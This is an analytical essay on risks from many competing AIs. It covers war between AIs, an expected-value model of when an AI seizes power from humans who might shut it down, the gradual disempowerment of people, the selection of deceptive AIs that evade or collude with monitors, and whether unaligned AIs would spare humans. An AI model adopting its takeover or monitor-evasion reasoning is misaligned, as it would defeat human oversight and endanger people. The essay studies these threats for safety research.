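*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites research suggesting that peace among great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions the theory that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War. Russia's rise took decades, but power could shift between AIs much faster. If two AIs started out equally capable, and one doubled its ability every two months while the other took three, the first would be four times as capable as the second after a year.

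AIs that could read each other's code or build a joint successor might avoid this problem. But binding commitments can also cause wars, as in a commitment race. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene. A government that wanted others to believe its AI's threats would then have a reason to give up its power to call off an attack.

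### Why humans would bear the cost

The cost of 10 in the first example is what each AI loses, and it doesn't include human deaths. An AI with copies in several buried data centres might hardly be affected by smoke that ruined the world's harvests. The series of posts that includes Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) separates two dangers. AIs might fail to avoid a war that harms even them, and a war that is terrible for humans might do the AIs very little harm.

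War is also more likely if the AIs would lose little by fighting. The range of deals that both AIs prefer to war is only as wide as their combined losses, which are 20 in the example. If each AI's losses were only 1, the range would shrink to 2, and the AIs would fight if their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 102%. Human losses widen the range only if at least one of the AIs cares about them.

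In a close war, the power stations that gave humans bargaining power with one side would also make them a target for the other.

An arms race between AIs could be deadly even without a war. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects that an AI developing its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. The commenter guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay such an AI by closer to a month than a year. An AI with no rivals might accept that delay if it even slightly preferred to keep humans alive, but it would have much more to lose by waiting if its nearest rival were two weeks behind.

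### One AI with a reason to fight

A balance of power might also be only as stable as its most aggressive member. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, starts with a single AI that earns 1 unit of reward per period until humans shut it down. The chance of a shutdown in each period is p, and the AI values each period γ times as much as the one before. It can cooperate forever, or it can pay a one-off cost C to take over, after which nobody can shut it down. The two choices are worth:

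cooperate: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

take over: γ / (1 − γ) − C

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward to the AI, and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the takeover. The AI therefore takes over unless it would lose at least about 49 periods of reward by doing so. Saklakov then argues that if an AI would lose nothing by taking over, humans who know this will try to shut it down first, so peace can't be stable.

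Saklakov conjectures that the same applies to groups of AIs. If even one AI had nothing to lose by seizing power, it could start an arms race or a war that drew in the rest, so peace would probably require every advanced AI to prefer it. Saklakov does not prove this and offers no theorems about more than one AI.

The single-AI model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but rival AIs might prevent that. If a failed takeover left the AI with nothing, then with the same figures it would need a better than 51% chance of success, even if the attempt itself used up no resources. If humans were also less likely to shut it down, with p at 0.1%, it would need a 92% chance. Rivals that kept its chances below these levels would remove its incentive to attempt a takeover, so the conjecture could be true even if a balance of power usually worked. But the balance would have to deter every AI all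 the time, including any that had just made a secret discovery.

Alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent war either. Saklakov notes that two aligned AIs might still fight over slightly different goals or over resources that only one of them could have.

### The production web

Humans could also lose without any fighting. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about ordinary companies that goes roughly like this:

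1. Several technology firms sell software that studies a company's finances, work and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.
3. The most automated companies make deals faster than anyone else, and they increasingly trade with each other. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they no longer need supplies from anyone else. Critch calls this group the production web.
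4. One company develops an AI engineer that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human staff of most of these companies, who retire on generous terms.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so it switches to digital currencies and regulators lose their paper trail. Its goods are so cheap that nobody can show the harm to consumers that antitrust cases require.
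6. By the time people are certain that the companies aren't working for them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out. Machines can do without these things, but humans can't.

Nobody in the story plans to harm humans. Critch also tells other versions, which change the details but end the same way. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence.

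Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. In a harmless example, friends are walking to a restaurant and one stops to look in a shop window. The others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because a company that slows down to consult its human directors loses customers to its rivals.

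Shutting down or aligning one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place. Critch thinks people should give AIs strong preferences against harming humanity and also reduce the pressure to compete. He thinks more research is needed on how much pressure is tolerable.

### Institutions that need people less

Critch's story is mostly about companies, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments, culture and the economy have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people to function. We have never seen how well these systems serve people once they can run without human participation.

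Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make coffee because people want it and can buy it, mostly with money they earn by working. If AIs do the work, that money will go to others, and companies will produce what those others want instead. People might still live well on investments or state benefits, even if almost all economic activity served AIs. In a worse case, AIs would outbid people for necessities.

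States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with one funded by oil, where the government can ignore its citizens more easily because it doesn't depend on their taxes. A government with automated police and soldiers would no longer have to worry about mutinies either.

Less obviously, AIs could harm humans by changing which ideas spread. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs write, recommend and read most of the world's text, an idea could spread however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and some models from other companies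 now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

When people lose influence in one of these systems, they also become less able to use the others to repair it. For example, citizens could vote for a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, but they would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

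This process could start while people are still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. Those teams could win business by working faster, even if their output reflects human values less well. The economy might then drift away from what people want, even though a human signs every document.

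Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts like this one leave out resistance. According to Jedlička, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, but in reality people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of powerful AI might cause social upheaval before the AI arrives.

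This is a good reason to doubt that humans would lose power smoothly. But strikes work only while employers need workers, so the criticism applies mainly to the years before automation is complete. Jedlička doesn't predict a good outcome either. Major social conflict could stop the process, but it could also persuade governments to automate their police sooner.

### Selection among AIs

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks made a similar argument based on evolution. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, he argues that evolutionary pressures generally favour selfish species, that future AIs will probably be among them, and that this could lead to human extinction. Natural selection needs only variation, copying and differences in success. Companies already produce many versions of their AIs, copy the ones that do well and retire the others. If versions that give less to humans earn more and spread faster,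 AIs could become more selfish even if no individual AI ever changed its goals.

One objection is that people choose which AIs to copy, so this is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. Wolves became friendlier to humans because people kept the friendly ones. Such breeding works only if breeders can tell which animals are friendly and are willing to give up unfriendly ones that hunt better.

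Mohseni provides a model in which both outcomes are possible. Suppose that AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned AIs leave humans a share x of what they have, and misaligned AIs leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned AIs spread if

σ × q < x

For example, suppose aligned AIs leave humans 10% of what they have, and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 30% of what those AIs have. The expected penalty for misalignment is 15%, which is more than the 10% that aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned AIs die out. If better deception lowers the chance of being caught to 30%, the expected penalty falls to 9% and the misaligned AIs take over. Developers who retire a bad model and customers who abandon it also count as monitors.

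The outcome is less stable if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because the misaligned ones won't report each other. In the first case, with a 15% penalty, misaligned AIs would still die out if they started as less than a third of the population. Above a third, there would be too few honest monitors to stop them. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

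Mohseni also argues that one well-aligned AI wouldn't be enough. If several AIs care about humans, each can leave the giving to the others, and those that give less grow faster. But in the model, the problem is easy to solve if humans need only a tiny share, because a equally small penalty is then enough to protect them.

### Whether aligned AIs would let it happen

That point is close to the centre of a long argument under Critch's post. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the AIs in the story are simply misaligned, because they don't serve their owners. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed. He accepted that companies with aligned AIs would also automate completely, trade with each other and produce as efficiently as possible, but said they would use the proceeds as their shareholders wished. If the shareholders were running out of food and oxygen, an aligned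 AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

Critch replied by describing how humans might lose control. At first, the AI that runs a company meets regularly with its human board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but they fail to agree on it, and antitrust law may hinder such an agreement.

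Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. Even 0.9999 becomes practically zero when raised to the power of a million. This is a fair warning against treating nearly aligned AI as fully aligned, but the arithmetic applies only if errors multiply and nobody corrects them. An AI that noticed its mistakes and asked its owners about them might get closer to what they wanted over time.

Christiano wasn't persuaded, because he sees this as a standard example of misalignment: the AI keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. If the AI knows that its actions will lead to its owners' deaths and carries on whenever they aren't checking, he thinks the obvious remedy is better alignment.

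Another commenter asked why the AIs wouldn't arrange the slowdown themselves, since an AI that served its company well would foresee the danger, tell the board and negotiate with other companies' AIs. Critch thought such bargains would succeed more easily for simple aims than for complicated ones. For example, the parts of rival societies that care only about production could cooperate smoothly while the societies as a whole were still arguing about how to protect family life. Christiano didn't see why producers would cooperate like this. An American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese manufacturers would lose out to one that charged for them, and charging would also benefit America.

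Carl Shulman, who also studies the long-term effects of AI, pointed out that few parties would need to agree. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. The AI and chip industries were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn them. Shulman accepted that America and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger.

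The same disagreement came up about war. One commenter imagined governments handing military decisions to AIs because the AIs had done well at everything else. In this scenario, the AIs sincerely recommend threatening automatic retaliation, and a crisis triggers it too quickly for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irrevocably hand their weapons to such incompetent systems, and thought very powerful AIs could forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure that leaders would know which of their AIs' skills to trust.

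*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* supports Critch on this point. It argues that several AIs could fail catastrophically at bargaining even if each was aligned, and that people can't safely leave the problem to the AIs, so developers would need to make their systems compatible beforehand.

Christiano has the better argument about the end of Critch's story. It is hard to imagine an AI that serves its owners well in any meaningful sense but lets them suffocate while it builds another factory. Critch's argument is stronger about the beginning, when companies are still deciding which AIs to use and how closely to supervise them. Christiano largely agrees about that stage. He expects many customers to be fairly happy with misaligned AIs that appear to do a good job, so commercial pressure may not produce safe ones. Both worry about a slow catastrophe, but disagree mainly about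 whether extra researchers should work on alignment or on bargaining between companies and countries.

In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually loosen their control over AI until humanity died out, and at most a 3% chance that a single power would take over. By 2024, according to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would die out as a result of gradually handing over control, with the handover most likely in the 2030s. These estimates are one person's judgements and were not calculated from a model.

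The exchange was mostly about shareholders, and most people own few shares. An AI that serves its owner perfectly has no duty to the owner's former employees. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states applies even if every AI is aligned with somebody, because a government whose AIs obey it can ignore its citizens. As Mohseni puts it, the alignment problem then moves from the machines to the people who control them. Christiano's reply therefore holds much better for people who have their own AI, or a government that still answers to them, than for everyone else.

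### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of national income goes to workers and how much to AIs, how many major business decisions AIs make, and how much money AIs spend unsupervised. For culture and politics, they suggest measuring how much popular content humans still create and how complicated laws have become. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even for military AI alone. It suggests that long-term studies might detect a loss of control before its worst effects occur.

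Most of these figures would show whether people were becoming less necessary, but they wouldn't settle the argument between Christiano and Critch, because both expect companies to automate completely. Wages could fall to nothing even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

A more useful test would examine what happens when owners ask for something that would make their company less competitive. Researchers could recruit heavily automated companies whose owners were willing to give such instructions, for example to close a polluting plant or to pause for a week and explain recent decisions. They could record whether the AIs complied, how long it took, and how often owners gave such instructions without prompting. They would also need to test each AI separately, with no rival threatening the business, to see whether it followed its owner's wishes and volunteered bad news.

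If Christiano is right, companies whose AIs passed the separate tests would keep obeying costly instructions however fierce the competition. If Critch is right, control would weaken even in those companies, fastest in the most competitive industries, and often because owners had stopped supervising them. In that case, a rule that slowed every competitor equally would restore much of the supervision without any change to the AIs.

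Researchers could run an equivalent test for people who own no AI by checking whether government policy still follows what voters want as taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. If policy stopped following voters' wishes even where the government's AIs reliably obeyed elected officials, better-aligned AIs wouldn't solve the problem.

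## Whether unaligned AIs would leave humans a small share

If the AIs end up serving nobody and together control nearly everything, humans might still survive, because keeping them alive would take only a tiny share of the AIs' resources. An AI that could use billions of galaxies however it liked would give up very little by leaving humans one planet.

An unaligned AI would still need some reason to give humans a small share. It might care about them slightly, or someone else with power might offer it something in exchange for keeping them alive. Some people also hope that an AI that is very good at making decisions would give humans something in return for building it.

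### The price of sparing Earth

To keep Earth livable instead of boiling its oceans, an AI would have to delay its industrial expansion by perhaps a month, during which some distant galaxies would move out of its reach. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth.

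Paul Christiano notes in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on honouring gods they don't believe in.

But the small size of the share doesn't help if the AI has no reason at all to leave it to humans. Nate Soares, who wrote the post, points out that a completely indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun's energy and the energy in living things, because it can take both. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans, since people who have built one superintelligence might build another. One commenter replied that the AI would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent police officers to every human. That would keep humans from building a rival, but the AI would still have to want humans around enough to devote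 resources to policing them.

### Whether AIs might be slightly kind

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares tells a story about humans who meet a spacefaring horde of ants. The ants politely say that they would love to kill everyone and take their resources, but will trade instead because humans are too powerful. When the humans suggest that all sentient beings naturally respect one another, the ants reply that this is a human idea.

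Soares would count a universe full of strange minds enjoying themselves in strange ways as a success, even if the future didn't belong to humans. He fears that an AI will instead fill the universe with elaborate activity that nobody is there to experience. He argues that wanting other beings to get what they want is a human value, and that an AI won't acquire it just by being intelligent or having complicated goals.

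Christiano agrees that kindness isn't automatic, but argues that humans would need very little of it. Humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Anyone sure that AIs would spend less than a trillionth must think AIs will be a million times less kind than humans.

Christiano also sees several ways an AI might pick up a little kindness. Developers train it to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and reward it for treating people well. Messy goals give kindness more chances to appear. If an AI had a thousand minor drives, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was.

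Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a long series of accidents that AI training won't repeat. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano thinks a long list of causes supports the opposite conclusion, because if ten different things can each make a mind kinder, another sort of mind will probably have a few such causes of its own. But he concedes that evolution shaped people's feelings before they were clever enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer. If kindness made the AI do worse in training, it might eventually disappear.

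Soares's other objection is that an AI could care about humans in the wrong way. Soares suspects that people who met a young alien species would try to teach it friendship, not simply grant its wishes. Soares and Yudkowsky give more examples in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them.

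Christiano replies that ordinary kind people ask the creatures they want to help, and try a different plan if those creatures hate the first one. This seems right about most people, and an AI that had learned kindness from them might also have learned to ask. The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep humans and alter them to suit itself instead of killing them, though many people would not consider that much better.

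Comments on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raise a harder problem, which is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of what you have. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you buy only peaches, rather than an apple every hundredth time. Likewise, an AI that had to give up a galaxy to save Earth might prefer the galaxy, even if it already had a billion others.

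Greenblatt replies that some motives do work like a budget. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But that is again an observation about humans, and nobody knows whether an AI's preferences would have the same form. Current models' values resemble people's, which is mild evidence for Christiano's view, but this finding comes from questionnaires, where a model gives up nothing by answering kindly.

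In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. Another commenter put the chance at 25% at most. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to be nearly certain that an AI won't care, but it doesn't show that an AI probably will.

### Whether a good decision-maker would return the favour

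Superintelligences that can read each other's code might cooperate even when they could gain by cheating. This doesn't necessarily mean they would cooperate with humans too. One argument that they would is that humans made the AI and released it, so perhaps it would owe them something and honor that obligation.

Soares argues against this idea in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), starting from Newcomb's problem. You can take box A alone or take both box A and box B. Box B holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in box A only if it expected you to take box A alone. If the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, people who take only box A get more money on average, and under the decision theories Soares favours, that is the right choice.

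Now suppose that someone has already decided whether to fill box A without trying to predict your choice. Under the same decision theories, you should take both boxes. An agent that follows these theories gave up the $1,000 in the original puzzle because the million depended on its choice, not out of generosity.

Soares gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips. It will cooperate with an agent whose cooperation depends on the AI's own, because that gets it more paperclips. It won't cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, since the rock will do the same thing whatever the AI does. A laboratory that releases an AI because a competitor is close behind is much like the rock, because its decision depends little on whether the AI will cooperate.

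Suppose an AI locked in a box offers you half the universe to let it out. You can't follow its reasoning, but you think there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word. That makes the offer worth a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than whatever the next laboratory's AI will give you, so you open the box. But the AI gains nothing by being honest, because you would also have opened the box for a liar that looked the same, and the liar would keep everything.

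In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Soares and Yudkowsky compare trusting an AI's promise to buying a used car. The car costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 to you if it works and nothing if it doesn't. You might buy it if you are more than 80% sure that it works. But if the salesman can see that you know nothing about cars, he will bring out a broken one. An honest AI would want to prove its honesty, but a dishonest one has even more to gain by faking the proof. An early AI might also make a promise sincerely and not feel bound by it after becoming a superintelligence, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

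People who could tell which AIs would keep their word would have a better option than bargaining. Soares suggests that they could store the AI on a disk until it wrote the code for another AI that they could see would serve them. Telling which AIs would keep their word takes most of the skill needed to solve alignment, so bargaining is a poor fallback for people who haven't solved it.

Greenblatt accepts that decision theory won't win humans a large part of the universe but thinks a tiny part is a separate question, while Soares doubts it would win them even a tiny part. Soares estimates that one star system is roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so an AI might give it up if there were even a tiny chance that humans had made their decision depend on its honesty. But ruling out a chance as small as 10⁻²⁴ takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, and Soares expects a superintelligence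 could get that evidence by studying how the humans decided.

### Who might pay for humans

An unaligned AI might still keep humans because someone else wants them. In the simplest case, it expects to meet aliens and stores scans of human brains in case the aliens will buy them. Soares finds this plausible, though the aliens would then decide what happened to the people in the scans.

The stranger possibility is acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate but can each predict what the other will do. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends a version of it:

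1. In some possible histories, humans solve alignment and end up with the resources of the universe.
2. Those humans run simulations of AIs that believe they have just taken over the world.
3. They reward the AIs that spare the simulated humans with some of whatever those AIs want.
4. An AI that has really taken over can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare the humans in front of it.

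Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson wrote in 2007, and it appears briefly in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Despite the title of his post, Matolcsi denies that the idea is a trick, because the AI would get more of what it wanted on average.

Whether the reward is large enough depends on how often humans solve alignment. Suppose they solve it in one history out of ten and set aside a millionth of the universe for rewards, while an AI gives up a billionth to spare humans in each of the other nine. Averaged over all ten histories, the reward is about 110 times what the AI gives up. If humans solve alignment in only one history out of a thousand, the reward is barely larger than what the AI gives up.

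Soares thinks the successful humans would waste much of the payment because they wouldn't know which AIs had won in the other histories. They might reward one that wants paperclips when the real one wants gold obelisks. In the one-in-ten case, they could waste 99% of the payment on AIs that never existed and still just break even. In the one-in-a-thousand case, they could waste almost none of it. The scheme is therefore least reliable if alignment is very hard, which is when people would need it most.

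Soares also expects a superintelligence to notice when it is in the real world, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation could. Soares thinks threatening to punish simulated AIs that misbehave would be worse than useless, because an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that some aliens might pay more for humans frozen in their present state than for humans left to live as they please. Greenblatt put the chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to keep people alive at about 75%, provided that the AIs care about this sort of trade and nobody pays more for something else. The commenter thought the chance should be no higher than 50%, and would have put it below 1% but for doubts about the reasoning as a whole. These estimates are far apart and nobody can test them, so the prospect of payment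 is a reason not to be certain of extinction, but hardly something to rely on.

### How many people might die anyway

A motive strong enough to stop an AI from carelessly boiling the oceans may be far too weak to stop it from killing people who are in its way, so Greenblatt treats the takeover itself as a separate danger. A weak AI might find that a pandemic would greatly improve its chances of taking over, and failed attempts could kill many people before one succeeded.

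Greenblatt's original estimates, all of which assume that unaligned AIs do seize effectively all power, were roughly as follows:

| Cause of death | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including a 15% chance of extinction |
| An AI that actively wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction |
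| The takeover, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | A quarter of people die on average, with a 5% chance of extinction |

Altogether, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He later became less optimistic about industrial expansion and raised his estimate of the chance that it would kill most people, or do something about as bad to them, to about 35%. Christiano similarly estimated about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions.

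Another critic thought the average obscured two very different outcomes. The critic argued that people would fight back as the oceans heated up, and would either stop the AI early or force it to destroy their ability to resist, after which little would protect the survivors. The critic expected a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average, mostly because it would usually kill nearly everyone. This is a fair objection to treating humans as bystanders, although a sufficiently powerful AI might disarm them without killing them.

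### What changes if there are many AIs

As with alignment, having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one cares about humans, unless the same training method determines whether they all do. But an AI that shares the world with nineteen others has to defend Earth from them or compensate them for leaving it alone. Suppose that sparing Earth takes a billionth of all resources and the caring AI owns 5% of them. It would have to give up a fifty-millionth of its own resources, so it must care twenty times as much as a sole ruler would need to. That is still very little, and the AI might be able to spare Earth this way if the AIs could make a deal.

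If the AIs can't all pause together, one that pauses to protect Earth loses far more. Suppose twenty AIs are the same size and each doubles its industry every month. If only one pauses for a month to protect Earth, it ends up half as large as each of its rivals, and its share of the total falls from 5% to 2.6%. If shares stay at that level, it has lost about half of everything it would have had. If all twenty had paused together, each would have lost about a billionth.

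This is why Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. Soares worries less about long fights over resources because he expects one AI to win quickly.

The small-share argument is therefore weakest in a world with many competing AIs, which many people hope would be safer than a world ruled by one. A single ruler could spare humans on a whim, but rivals could spare them only by agreeing to slow down. A deal between AIs might therefore save human lives even if humans had no part in negotiating it. Such a deal would be easier to police than most, because every AI could watch Earth and see who was digging it up.

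Greenblatt adds that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from killing people on a huge scale. A commenter disagreed and argued that almost any unaligned AI would want humans out of the way unless it was so powerful that it could ignore them. Both arguments count against relying on a balance of power to protect humans, since an AI with strong rivals is less able to ignore humans.

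Competition among AIs wouldn't necessarily get humans a better deal for releasing one, either. Soares notes that if several laboratories have similar AIs, an AI could make its deal with another AI that asks for less than humans do. The other AI might also be able to check that the promise was real, which humans can't do.

### What a small share would be worth

A small share helps more with survival than with the other two meanings of "safe", though less than the word "spared" suggests. An AI could wreck the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and dispose of their bodies. Greenblatt counts the second case as death only if the person wouldn't have accepted it on reflection. The share would also come too late for anyone who had died in the takeover.

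A small share would give humans almost no influence. They might run their own affairs inside their territory, but an AI that worried about competition would be very unlikely to let them build another superintelligence there. If they disliked the terms, they would have nothing to bargain with and nobody to appeal to. If the AI kept humans alive as part of a trade with aliens or simulators, it would have reason to listen to its trading partners rather than to the humans.

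Whether the future could still go well depends on what one wants from it. Someone who mainly wants their family and a few million other people to live happily might be nearly satisfied with one planet. Soares wants the galaxies to be full of beings who enjoy their lives, and would consider almost all of that lost. Christiano is less sure that the rest of the universe would be worthless, because what the AIs wanted might be as rich and strange as what humans want.

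The billionth in Greenblatt's estimate is the share of the reachable universe that the AI would lose by waiting, not a share it would give to humans. A billionth might contain a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, but even if the AI lost that much to the delay, humans could still have only the Earth.

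## What changes if AIs reliably serve people

Humans could hope for far more than one planet if some of the superintelligences worked for them. They wouldn't have to rely on an AI's mild kindness or its respect for property, because their own AIs could trade, bargain and, if necessary, fight for them. How much of the future they kept would depend on whether an AI that serves people can compete with one that doesn't.

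### Copying the winning strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the main reason to think a world with many superintelligent AIs can be safe for humans if the AIs reliably serve people. The name comes from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts you, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use that strategy as if going second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

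Christiano applies the idea to influence over the future. Suppose unaligned AIs hold 1% of the world's resources, and humans hold the other 99% and have aligned AIs that are just as capable. A group of humans with the same resources as the unaligned AIs could have its own AIs copy whatever the unaligned AIs do to gain influence, such as building chip factories or launching space probes. If the humans are divided into 99 such groups, then by symmetry the unaligned AIs and each human group should expect to end up with 1% of the influence, so humans keep their 99%.

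People can decide later what they want from the distant future. For now, they only need what Christiano calls flexible influence, meaning things like energy, materials and computing power that they can use for whatever they choose. An AI that wants paperclips has to start by gathering the same things, so its simple goal gives it no obvious early advantage.

If the assumption is right, humans' influence doesn't depend on two blocs of AIs being evenly matched, or on anyone needing human workers. Their influence also lasts, because people's own AIs improve along with the others. But the assumption only lets humans keep the share they start with. If unaligned AIs already held 99% of everything when the first aligned AI appeared, humans would keep only 1%, even if the aligned AI copied the others' strategies perfectly.

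### Where copying fails

Christiano thinks the difficulty of alignment is the most likely reason for the assumption to fail. If the only very capable AIs people could build wanted paperclips, building one would be a good plan for anyone who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else.

Some of the other problems would remain even if alignment were solved. An AI that serves people has to keep them alive, so a rival can threaten it with an engineered plague. The aligned AI can't make the same threat in return, though it could threaten the power stations and chip factories that its rival depends on. Christiano suggests that in the extreme case people could go into storage until the danger had passed, but most would hate to live in a world where that was necessary.

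If an AI does whatever its user wishes, a rival can also gain control of it by changing what the user wants, without touching its code. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in carefully controlled settings, but few would accept that. An AI with fixed goals wouldn't need to restrict its contacts this way.

Bargaining may favour whoever has less to lose. An AI that doesn't mind a ruined Earth can credibly threaten to ruin it, and can take risks that humans couldn't take without endangering what they want to protect. AIs whose goals are easy to write down may also find it easier to merge them, as in a value handshake, than people who can't say exactly what they want. People also want to live well in the meantime, so if the fastest way to grow is to cover farmland with factories, they won't want their AIs to do it.

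Another objection is that people may not be able to follow an AI's best plans. Suppose an unaligned AI finds a strategy whose first ten years look pointless to any human. An aligned AI might find the same strategy, but if it defers to its user, it needs the user's approval. The user can approve without understanding, which gives up much of the control that alignment was supposed to provide, or refuse and fall behind. This looks to me like the hardest of the problems to solve, because it gets worse as AIs improve.

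### What a handicap costs over time

Most of these problems would make aligned AIs somewhat less competitive, so they are forms of alignment tax. Whether a small tax matters depends on whether it sets an AI back once or keeps slowing its growth.

Suppose aligned and unaligned AIs each start with half of all resources, and the unaligned half grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. If the aligned side pays a one-off cost of 5% and then grows just as fast, it has 0.475 for every 0.5 on the other side, or about 49% of the total, for good. If it pays nothing at first but grows at 95% a year instead of 100%, its share after t years is

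1 / (1 + e^(0.05t))

| Years | Share after a one-off cost of 5% | Share with 5% slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 49% | 38% |
| 20 | 49% | 27% |
| 50 | 49% | 8% |
| 100 | 49% | 0.7% |

Growth this fast can't last. In twenty years the unaligned side would become about 485 million times as large, and at some point it would run out of planets it could reach. If both sides stopped growing at year 20 and left each other alone, the aligned side would keep its 27%. Slowing both sides equally wouldn't reduce the aligned side's loss, because the loss depends on how much growth remains when the race starts, however many years that growth takes.

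Feeding people is one of the smaller burdens on aligned AIs. Suppose they use 5% of their starting resources to keep humans comfortable, the same amount every year, forever. At these growth rates, this has exactly the same long-run effect as giving up 5% once, because the yearly amount soon becomes trivial beside the size of the economy. The dangerous burdens are those that grow with the AI, such as waiting for a person to approve each decision. In Critch's production web scenario, company boards stopped meeting with the AI for this reason.

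Aligned AIs could also slow the growth of unaligned AIs' resources. In the example, the aligned AIs would hold their share steady if they destroyed or confiscated 5% of the unaligned side's resources a year. That would be difficult against an equally powerful opponent but might be ordinary police work against a few rogue AIs.

### Containing a few rogue AIs

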